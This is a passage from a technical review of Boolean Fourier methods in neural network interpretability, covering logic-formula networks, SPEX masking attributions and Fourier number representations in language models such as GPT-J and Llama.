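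Because codes overlap, two inputs from different ANDs can also activate some neurons. For example, b₃ and b₄ both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4. Neurons with negative output weights, such as neuron 3, help cancel these false signals. Neuron 3 has positive weights for b₃ and b₄, so it lowers the score when both are on. Its weights for the true pair, b₃ and b₁₁, have opposite signs, so it lowers the score much less when those two are on.

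To recover the formula without running the network, Adler and colleagues compared the absolute values of each input's first-layer weights. They paired each input in an AND with the input whose absolute weights correlated most closely with its own. Over ten random formulas for each setting, this method almost always recovered the entire formula when the network had enough training data to generalise.

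They also tested ANDs of four variables out of 32, in networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. With four ANDs and 64 neurons, each AND had about 14 code neurons, while random signs would give about two. Codes become scarcer as the formula grows. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive. Since each code neuron uses four positive weights, j neurons and ℓ inputs leave room for about

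jℓ/(16k)

code neurons per AND when there are k ANDs. For 32 neurons, inputs and ANDs, this gives two, which matched the trained networks. Errors appeared at about this point for all three sizes. The formula neglects overlaps between codes, and the match with training error is a correlation, but it does explain why the networks failed when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons.

Another network learned to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits. Adler and colleagues extracted a code for each possible position and checked which codes were active on new inputs. The active codes gave the exact positions of all such runs on 82.6% of inputs, although the network was trained only on yes-or-no labels. The codes therefore correspond to information inside the network that isn't in its single output. When used to give yes-or-no answers, the codes were wrong about 7% of the time,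 compared with 1 to 2% for the full network, so they leave out part of the computation.

### A transformer that tries every assignment

The 2-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula such as (b₀ OR b₁) AND (b₁ OR NOT b₂). In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It reached 99.76% accuracy on new formulas.

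The network's first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, attention goes mainly to the two variables of that clause, so the network stores the clause there. Attention in the second layer then gathers the clauses at the final position. Of the 512 hidden neurons in that layer, 34 matter for the answer. Each is active for formulas that are true under certain assignments, and high activity in any one of them makes the network answer "satisfiable". This is a brute-force search, which is feasible because five variables have only 32 assignments. Testing one assignment means taking an AND over ten clauses, which is simple in logic but has a long Fourier expansion.

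Palumbo and colleagues tested the explanation with four axioms, which require translations from activations to the algorithm's variables and back. Two of the axioms compare the network's internal state with the algorithm's. For one, the algorithm is run from the beginning up to a given step, and for the other, only that step is run, starting from the network's own state. The other two axioms use the same two kinds of run to replace part of the network's computation and test whether its final answer changes. For the two steps below, both kinds of run gave practically the same error rates, which are upper limits at 95% confidence.

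| Step | Internal state differs | Final answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluating assignments, with decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Evaluating assignments, with simple ORs | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The last two rows give two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple version treats each neuron as an OR over a set of assignments. The decision trees also allow an assignment to reduce a neuron's activity, as happens in the real network. The trees predict the neurons better, but the simple version preserves the final answer more often. Since one active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", many errors in the others don't affect the output. The replacements worked well only when Palumbo and colleagues set the active neurons to an artificially high value. Otherwise, the two versions changed 24.9% and 13.5% of the answers.

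The same axioms show a gap in the explanation of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues. The explanation passed perfectly when internal values counted as equal if they had the same effect on the final answer. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the predicted cosines and sines of w(a + b) to one decimal place, the values failed to match on every input. The Fourier explanation thus captures how the hidden layer affects the final answer, but not the layer's exact values.

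### Thousands of explanations for exclusive-or

Méloux and colleagues also counted how many explanations passed their tests on the small exclusive-or network. They found 85 sub-networks that computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When they swapped internal values to test just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to match an algorithm's variables to groups of neurons.

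As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of sub-network interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the largest sub-networks. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the sparsest did not narrow them to one.

Ambiguity is likely in this task because two bits have only four combinations, and many gates can fit so few values. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But ambiguity also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

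These results matter for any method that claims a unique decomposition, because a decomposition is unique only within its basis. Exclusive-or is a single term in the Fourier basis and b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ in the Möbius basis, and each expansion is unique in its own basis. Evidence that a network uses a particular basis therefore has to come from its internal values and from interventions.

### One spectrum, different codes

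The OR of eight ANDs that Adler and colleagues studied has 65,536 Fourier coefficients, all nonzero. Excluding the constant, it takes about 3,350 of them to capture 90% of the squared weight. The spectrum still reveals the formula, because the coefficient for two inputs from the same AND is three times as large in magnitude as the coefficient for two inputs from different ANDs, and has the opposite sign. But the spectrum can't show which neurons form the codes.

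Adler and colleagues trained three networks on one such formula. The first received the bits directly, and the other two each received them mixed by a different fixed matrix. The first-layer weights of those two looked random until the researchers multiplied them by the corresponding mixing matrix, which revealed the codes. The three networks had different codes, although the formula, and therefore its spectrum, was the same.

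Logically equivalent formulas have the same output spectrum, so the spectrum also can't show which one a network uses. Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of eight ORs and expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs. Instead, the neurons detected pairs in which both bits were off, and negative output weights made the output "false" whenever such a pair was detected. The network had learned the negation of an OR of ANDs, which has the same truth table.

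Fourier coefficients of the hidden neurons can tell such circuits apart. A network can compute the AND of two bits with the single neuron ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1), or with three neurons as

b₁ + b₂ + ReLU(1 − b₁ − b₂) − 1

The two networks produce identical outputs, but the hidden neuron in the first has four Fourier coefficients of size 1/4, while two of the three neurons in the second have only a constant and a single-bit term.

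The Fourier coefficients of hidden neurons could even reveal the codes. Turning on a bit with a positive weight never lowers a ReLU neuron's output, so the signs of a neuron's single-bit coefficients follow from the signs of its weights. Reading the weights is easier in the first layer, but weights in later layers apply to other neurons instead of input bits, and Adler and colleagues have not yet worked out how to extract codes there. Fourier coefficients still relate a neuron in any layer directly to the input bits.

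## Boolean Fourier measurements on ordinary trained networks

Most trained networks don't take bits as input, and nobody knows in advance which basis suits the functions they compute. To expand such a function in parities, researchers must first choose what the bits represent. They have tried bits that record whether a hidden neuron is on or off, whether a word in the prompt is present or masked, and whether an attention head is intact or disabled.

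A few networks need no such translation. TurboAE is a neural network that encodes strings of bits so that they survive transmission errors. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applies the original Goldreich–Levin search to its three encoding blocks. Any string of bits is a valid input to TurboAE, so the search could choose its inputs freely. One block computes a parity, and for that block the search quickly found a single large coefficient.

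### Neurons as switches

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) records only whether each neuron in one hidden layer is on or off, and treats the rest of the network, from that layer to one output score, as a function of those bits. A large Fourier coefficient on a set of neurons means that the parity of their on/off states correlates with the score. Such sets could reveal information that several neurons hold jointly but no single neuron shows.

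Activation Spectroscopy is a version of the Goldreich–Levin search that uses only activation patterns found in real data and filters out sets that repeat information.

The first tests used input bits and a known function, the four-bit example from O'Donnell worked through earlier. Reing and colleagues hand-built a network that computes all 16 parities and adds them up, and trained a smaller one on the same function. They converted the measured coefficients into influences and compared these with scores from eight attribution methods, which rate how much each input contributes to an output. The table gives the distance from the true influences, where 0 is a perfect match.

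| Setting | Activation Spectroscopy | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built network | 0 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| One added input that never changes | 0 | 0.17 to 0.48 |
| 96 added random inputs, 1,000 samples | 0.04 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| 96 added random inputs, 50 samples | 0.19 | 0.25 to 0.69 |

The comparison favours Activation Spectroscopy, because influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients and the other methods aim to measure different quantities. Still, all eight gave credit to an input that never changes, which is an obvious defect.

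Activation Spectroscopy gives the same result for the hand-built and trained networks in the first two rows, because at the input layer it measures only the function a network computes. It therefore can't distinguish between different ways of computing that function. The hand-built network computes every parity, while the trained one has half as many layers and may work quite differently.

### Eight parities that fit equally well

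Reing and colleagues explain their filter with a function of five bits for which only four of the 32 possible inputs ever occur.

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₄ | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

On these four inputs, the output equals each of x₃, x₄ and x₁x₂. Setting the output to 0 on the other 28 inputs gives a function on all 32. Each coefficient is then the sum of four products of ±1, divided by 32, so it can be at most 4/32 = 1/8. Eight sets reach this maximum: {3}, {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, each with or without bit 5. The other 24 coefficients are zero. An analyst who found {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} first might conclude that the function combines all five bits, although one bit is enough to predict the output on the four inputs.

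The filter runs as the search builds each set. It rejects a new bit if that bit correlates on the data with a product of bits already in the set. It always rejects bit 5, because bit 5 always equals 1, which is the product of no bits. Bit 4 can't be added to {3}, and neither bit 3 nor bit 4 can be added to {1, 2}. This removes five of the eight sets and leaves {3}, {4} and {1, 2}.

Choosing a single set requires another rule. Reing and colleagues want descriptions that no simpler collection of bits could replace, which counts against {1, 2} but leaves {3} and {4} tied. One could also exclude any bit that repeats a set the search has already found. The result would then depend on the order of the bits, since the search would keep {1, 2} if it started there and {3} if it started with bit 3.

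Neither brevity nor order is evidence about the network. Three different networks could compute x₃, x₄ and x₁x₂ and still give the same outputs on the four inputs. Two more inputs would distinguish them, since only the first network outputs −1 when every bit except x₃ is 1, and only the second does when every bit except x₄ is 1. But both are among the 28 inputs whose outputs the method replaces with zero.

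### Pairs that the data do not contain

The Goldreich–Levin search estimates the weight of a bucket of coefficients from pairs of inputs that agree on every bit not yet processed. Reing and colleagues argue that sampling from the data is as good as sampling uniformly, up to a constant factor. This is correct for a single coefficient, since inputs outside the data add nothing to the average, but it isn't enough for a bucket, because both inputs in a pair have to be in the data.

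In the five-bit example, after the search decides bit 1, it needs pairs of inputs that agree on bits 2 to 5, but no two of the four inputs do. The only available pairs consist of an input and itself, and each contributes the square of the output, which is 1 whatever the function is. The sets with bit 1 and the sets without it therefore both get a weight of 4/64. These weights are correct, but they would be the same for any assignment of ±1 to the four inputs, so they can't guide the search. Useful pairs appear only after bit 2.

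With more bits, this stage lasts much longer. Until two examples agree on all the undecided bits, all buckets have equal weight, and their number doubles with each bit decided. For a million random patterns of 768 bits, a matching pair becomes likely only when about 39 bits are left, and by then there are 2⁷²⁹ tied buckets. Real neurons are correlated, so matches would come sooner, but not necessarily soon enough. One can also make matching pairs by editing activations and running the rest of the network on them, but many of the edited patterns would lie outside the data.

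The constant factor matters too. If D different patterns occur and we rescale the coefficients so that a perfect match on the data counts as 1, their squares add up to 2ⁿ/D (8 in the example) instead of 1. Parseval's identity then no longer guarantees a short list of large coefficients, so the running time is no longer guaranteed either.

### Digits and emotions

Reing and colleagues also applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits, treating each black-or-white pixel as a bit. The sets of pixels the method found for telling 0 from 8 lay on the bar across the middle of the 8. For 1 against 7, they lay mainly on the top bar of the 7. For telling each digit from all the others, the important pixels followed the digit's outline.

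The next experiment examined a hidden layer and varied dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step. More dropout led to smaller sets and to more neurons that were redundant with them. Both changes make sense, because losing random neurons is more likely to disrupt a code that needs many of them at once, and copies preserve information when a neuron is lost. The pattern suggests that the method detects a real feature of how the layer stores information.

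Reing and colleagues' largest test used a version of RoBERTa, a transformer, trained to label the emotion in short texts. In layer 10 the search returned sets of up to four neurons. They then ablated these sets on 6,400 sentences from the training data, setting active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their average activation. Ablating at least one of the sets changed the network's decision 32.4% of the time. Without the corresponding rate for random sets of the same size, it is hard to say how much of this is due to the search.

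In 0.96% of cases, ablating a group had a different effect from ablating single neurons. On one sentence about a horror podcast, ablating neuron 700 alone changed the label, but ablating neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters.

Adding separate contributions could produce the same result. Suppose the current label leads by 1 point, neuron 700 contributes 2 points to that lead, and the other two neurons each subtract 1. Removing neuron 700 alone reverses the lead, while removing all three leaves it at 1 point. The lead here is a sum of separate contributions, so it has no Fourier terms on pairs or triples of neurons.

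Reducing neurons to on or off also discards how strongly they fire. In every experiment, Reing and colleagues found that each on/off pattern corresponded to only one vector of activations. But in a layer with hundreds of neurons, almost every example may have its own pattern, so this result doesn't show that firing strength is irrelevant.

### Masked words as bits

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids the shortage of inputs by explaining one prompt at a time. It divides the prompt into n parts, such as words or sentences, and replaces some of them with a placeholder. Each input bit records whether one part is present. The function's value is the model's response to the masked prompt, for example its score for "positive review" or the log-probability of the answer it gave to the full prompt. The model can be run with any mask, so all 2ⁿ inputs are available.

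Kang and colleagues look for a few large coefficients on small sets of words. A prompt of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion sets of five, so they can't test each one. Their algorithm, SPEX, borrows from the theory of error-correcting codes:

1. **Sort the sets into bins.** Give every word a random label of eight bits. The label of a set is the exclusive-or of its words' labels, and all sets with the same label share one of 256 bins. Running the model on 256 suitable masks and transforming the results gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If the spectrum is sparse, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
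2. **Identify the set.** Choose some words and reverse their state in all 256 masks, so that present words become masked and masked words become present. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the chosen words. Repeating this with different choices gives each set a signature of plus and minus signs.
3. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove each identified coefficient from its bins in three independent sortings. Bins that held two large coefficients may now hold one, which the algorithm can identify in the next round.

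The method scales because of step 2. To find a single word among 1,000, one can number the words in binary and, for each of the ten digits, reverse all words that have a 1 in that digit. The ten resulting signs give the word's number. For a pair of words, they give only the exclusive-or of the two numbers, which many pairs share. SPEX therefore uses a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, which needs about 55 reversals for 1,000 words. The code can identify a set of words if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

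The total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs for 1,000 words, and 16,128 for ten. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the runs can happen in parallel.

Kang and colleagues chose parities over the ANDs of the Möbius expansion because parities are orthogonal, so small errors in the model's responses cause only small errors in the spectrum. Parity coefficients are easy to convert to AND coefficients afterwards, but the conversion multiplies an error in the coefficient of a five-word set by 32 in the corresponding AND term.

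### How well a short spectrum predicts the response

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX by using the terms it found to predict the model's response to 10,000 new random masks of the same prompt. They call the share of variance these predictions explain "faithfulness". A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative value means they are worse than always predicting the average.

They compared it with two common methods that give every word one score. LIME fits a weighted sum, with more emphasis on masks close to the full prompt. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all orders in which the words could be added. Interaction indices extend these scores to pairs and larger groups of words, but computing them requires listing every group.

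| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too costly |
| Questions about a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | too costly |
| Questions across articles, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
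| Questions across articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too costly |

SPEX is about as good as an exhaustive index for short inputs. Its advantage is on long inputs, where the only alternatives are single-word methods. By Parseval's identity, the best weighted sum of single words explains exactly the share of variance that lies on single-word terms, which is about 59% in the longest reviews. The interactions that SPEX found explain another 12 percentage points, leaving 29% unexplained. For these reviews, SPEX used 82 terms on average, fewer than the number of words.

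Some of the interactions also fit what people expect. On questions whose answer requires several sentences, SPEX recovered the sentences marked by human annotators more often than the indices did. Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

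A smaller Llama model got the same puzzle right 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative single-word terms to much of the last sentence, which was inessential to the puzzle. When Kang and colleagues deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This is useful evidence about the model's behaviour because it comes from changing the prompt itself rather than from another random mask.

### Fewer runs through a proxy

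Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number about tenfold using a regularity in the spectra. They took 20 examples from each of two tasks and listed the feature sets with the largest coefficients. When they removed one feature from a listed set, the smaller set was also on the list more than 80% of the time. Nearly every set could be built up one feature at a time from others on the list, much like the staircase functions that networks learn easily.

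Decision trees also learn such functions well, because each split can build on the previous one. ProxySPEX fits a large collection of small trees to the model's responses and reads the Fourier coefficients off the trees. If a tree splits on word i, and L and R are the expansions of its branches for the word masked and present, the whole tree has the expansion

(L + R)/2 + χᵢ · (L − R)/2

Working upwards from the leaves gives all the coefficients without running the model again. About 200 of them matched the accuracy of the full trees. Computing time fell by less than the number of runs, about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions.

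The ProxySPEX shortcut fails on functions that lack the regularity it relies on. Butler and colleagues tested a function made of ten unrelated parities of five bits each, and the trees did poorly. With a single parity, no first split improves a tree's fit more than any other, and gradient descent likewise gets almost no signal about which bits matter. ProxySPEX can therefore do poorly even on functions with very short Fourier expansions.

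In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also object that the coefficients describe the trees, which may differ from the model. The time needed to extract the coefficients grows exponentially with the depth of a tree, so ProxySPEX has to drop terms. Their method computes interaction scores directly from the trees, without parities, and can add an estimated correction for the difference between the trees and the model. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. The correction becomes noisy for large groups of features, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

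Expansions in terms other than parities can also be sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a related expansion into logical interactions and finds that the largest 3% to 5% of the terms closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of a prompt. Parities are a good basis for searching, but these results give no reason to think the model itself uses them.

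### What masking can and cannot guarantee

Computing the Fourier coefficients over all 2ⁿ masks solves the problem of tied coefficients, because no two parities are equal on that domain. But the model then has to process masked text, which it may never have seen in training. A random mask of a 1,000-word review nearly always hides between 450 and 550 words. The faithfulness in the table therefore measures how well SPEX predicts responses to reviews with about half their words hidden, and the original review is only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masked versions. The result also depends on how words are hidden. Inserting a placeholder, deleting the word and substituting a plausible word define three different functions, each with its own spectrum.

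Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) proved in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that some conflict between explaining an input and explaining its masked versions is unavoidable. They call an explanation efficient if it gives the model's exact output on the input it explains, and consistent if the same explanation applies to every masked version. An explanation with both properties would match the model's output on every masked version, so it could be simple only if the model were simple too.

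Suppose a model outputs 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/2.

| Words present | Model | Sum of Shapley values | Best fit with single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| One | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

The Shapley values are exact for the full prompt but wrong by 1/2 when one word is missing. The best fit keeps the constant and the two single-word Fourier terms. It is wrong by 1/4 everywhere, but its mean squared error is only 1/16, half that of the Shapley values. By Parseval's identity, this 1/16 is the square of the omitted pair coefficient. The Shapley values' larger error also explains how SHAP can score below zero in the tests by Kang and colleagues, which measure accuracy on random masks rather than on the full prompt.

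Zhang and colleagues therefore compare an explanation's coefficients with the true ones only on a fixed list of parities that people can read, such as all those on up to three features. The truthful gap is the sum of the squared differences. In their tests on film reviews, a regression on parities of up to three sentences had a gap of 0.174, compared with 1.390 for SHAP and 5.343 for LIME. This lead is expected, because the regression fits exactly the terms that the gap measures. If users accept several explanations for different groups of masks, the error falls further, but the explanations become less consistent.

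Many users want only a list of important features and some assurance that the list is reliable. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start from a prompt or image that shows only the selected features. They define its stability rate as the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when up to r other features come back at random. One can estimate this rate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

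N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough, however many features the input has. In image models, features selected by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those selected with gradients. In RoBERTa the methods hardly differed.

Jin and colleagues also found that averaging a model's output over random masks often made its predictions more stable, with little loss of accuracy when each feature stayed with probability λ of at least one half. They first tried to explain this with parities. Such averaging moves weight from each set down to all its subsets. With λ = 1/2, for example, the parity of two bits turns into

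(1 + χ₁ + χ₂ + χ₁χ₂)/4

The effect is much simpler in the Möbius expansion, where an AND of k features survives a random mask only if all k stay, so its coefficient is multiplied by λᵏ. Jin and colleagues used this to prove that averaging improves their lower bound on the stability rate. ANDs are the more natural basis for an operation that removes features, even though parities are easier to recover from noisy measurements.

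### Attention heads as bits

So far, masking has treated the model as a black box, and the spectrum describes only how the model behaves on variations of one prompt. Butler and colleagues describe ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before others investigate how the model computes with them. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) likewise presents SPEX and ProxySPEX as attribution through ablation.

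The same algorithm can analyze a model's internal parts if each bit represents one part. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. They analyzed three layers at a time, using one bit for each of the 96 heads. For each of 5,000 random selections of heads, they disabled the selected heads and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They used the resulting spectrum to predict which heads could be removed with the least loss of accuracy.

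On new questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned with single-head scores or the best of 5,000 random selections. The result held in early, middle and late layers. The interactions therefore contain information about the network's parts that is absent from single-head scores. Interactions between heads of the same layer made up a larger share of the spectrum in deeper layers.

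Two features of the experiment could create interactions by themselves. First, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to make up for the missing ones, so each head's effect depended on how many others in its layer were active. This applies at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in later layers. Second, accuracy depends on whether the right answer has the highest score, and such a threshold produces interaction terms even when the heads' contributions add up. For example, the majority function of three bits is a threshold on their sum, and it has a three-way term.

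These ablations reveal more about the mechanism than masked prompts do, because they show which internal parts the behaviour depends on, but they don't show what a head computes or how a later layer uses the result. Activation Spectroscopy can give similar information when the bits are hidden neurons, but its evidence is weaker because its interventions don't distinguish joint codes from plain addition. In modular addition, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues could match the Fourier terms to particular weights and directions, and then predict the effect of removing them.

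*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for interpretation methods. Even the lowest requires that a method's output reflect the system's internal decision-making and be useful to the people who rely on it. Sanchez and Yu count SPEX, which Yu helped develop, among the methods for language models that struggle to meet some of the levels. Predicting a model's responses to random masks, however accurately, doesn't test whether a method's output reflects the model's internal decision-making.

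## Case studies of number representations in language models

Decimal notation gives language models a possible reason to place numbers on circles, even though sums in the ordinary text they learn from don't wrap around at a prime. The last digit returns to the same value every ten numbers, and odd and even numbers alternate. A wave's period is the number of steps after which it repeats, and several research groups have found waves with matching periods in language models.

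### Coarse and fine parts of an answer

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 48-layer language model GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. Every number up to 520 is a single token (the unit of text the model reads and writes), so each of the 521 possible answers has its own logit. Each layer adds to these logits through attention and an MLP, a block of neurons.

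Zhou and colleagues wrote each of these contributions as a sum of waves over the numbers from 0 to 520. Among the short waves, those with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The MLPs also had strong long waves, which favour all numbers of roughly the right size. The researchers then measured accuracy after removing either all waves with periods above about 10.4 or all shorter ones.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
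|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the low-frequency Fourier components in the MLPs, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without the high-frequency components in attention, it missed by less than 6. This is good evidence that the MLPs mainly determine the size of the answer, while attention contributes more to the last digit.

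The filtering result is weaker evidence for the four particular periods, because the filter removed every short wave. Any list of logits that strongly favours one number over its neighbours contains short waves, so removing them should do some damage however the model adds.

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights. It reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no prominent periodic components with short periods. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from random weights, but 100% when it started with frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model. Those embeddings contain more than periodic components, so the result doesn't show that these components alone caused the improvement.

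### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The researchers approximated the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix C times a list of nine functions:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

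As a grows, the first term moves along a line while the others go round circles, so the researchers call the shape a generalised helix. To fit it, they reduced the activations to their 100 main directions of variation, called principal components, and found C by linear regression.

They tested the fit by patching, which means overwriting an activation in one prompt with a value taken or computed from another. They started from a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted one for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For GPT-J, the largest rises at any layer were:

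| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect, and the polynomial recovered 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. One fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the principal components, so GPT-J's number representations contain some structure that the helix does not capture.

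Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention copies the two helices to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

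Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric addition formulas to combine two helices into one, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix for a + b also explained less of the behaviour of Llama than of the other two models, and they think Llama may use additional algorithms.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the account fairly well. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were too high or too low by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, so a failure to carry doesn't seem to explain them. The logits usually had a dominant period of 10, which gives high scores to numbers 10 away from the right answer.

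### August plus six months in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle of months, although earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in one.

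The model represents numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 17, for example, is at position 1 for period 2, 2 for period 5 and 7 for period 10. August is month 8, so August plus six months gives 14, which is at position 0 for period 2, 4 for periods 5 and 10, and 14 for periods 20, 50 and 100. The prompts used offsets of up to 24 months, so the possible sums run from 2 to 36.

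| Period | August | Six | Sum | Sums still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All even numbers |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14, 34 |
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 14 |

The longer periods matter for distinguishing 4, which would mean April, from 14, which means February. In the measurements, however, only the circles with periods up to 10 overlapped significantly with the part of the activation that held the answer for months. Something else may therefore help separate April from February.

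Llama's accuracy supports the view that it converts months to numbers. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. If it moved round a circle of twelve months instead, both cases would be equally easy.

Patching gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues searched for small sets of directions that held the answer, then copied their contents between prompts. Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all month prompts, Llama gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to produce February.

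In the layer's MLP, 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the total) write strongly to the directions that hold the sum. The table shows accuracy after setting either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. For the three cyclic tasks, offsets were limited to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
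| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The neurons matter for all four tasks, but accuracy without them stays well above chance, so other parts of Llama must also contribute. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar overlap in Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, where a shared circuit handles symbolic sums, word problems and code.

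To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained probes, which are simple functions that read a quantity from activations. Their probes read the sine and cosine of a sum for each period. On prompts about months, weekdays and hours, they then overwrote those values in the activations with the values for a different sum. On average, the answers moved to the month, weekday or hour that matched the new sum.

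However, this required making the circles ten times their natural size. It also worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's post about the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The experiment shows that later layers can respond to the circles, but not that circles of normal size determine the answer. The patching and ablation experiments used natural sizes, but they changed whole sets of directions or neurons instead of the circles alone.

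Weekdays fit the pattern less well. The patching results made sense only if Monday was numbered 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Differences from modular addition networks

The non-zero frequencies modulo 113 are interchangeable, and each gives every number its own position. The periods of Llama's short circles are based on decimal notation, and many numbers share each position on these circles.

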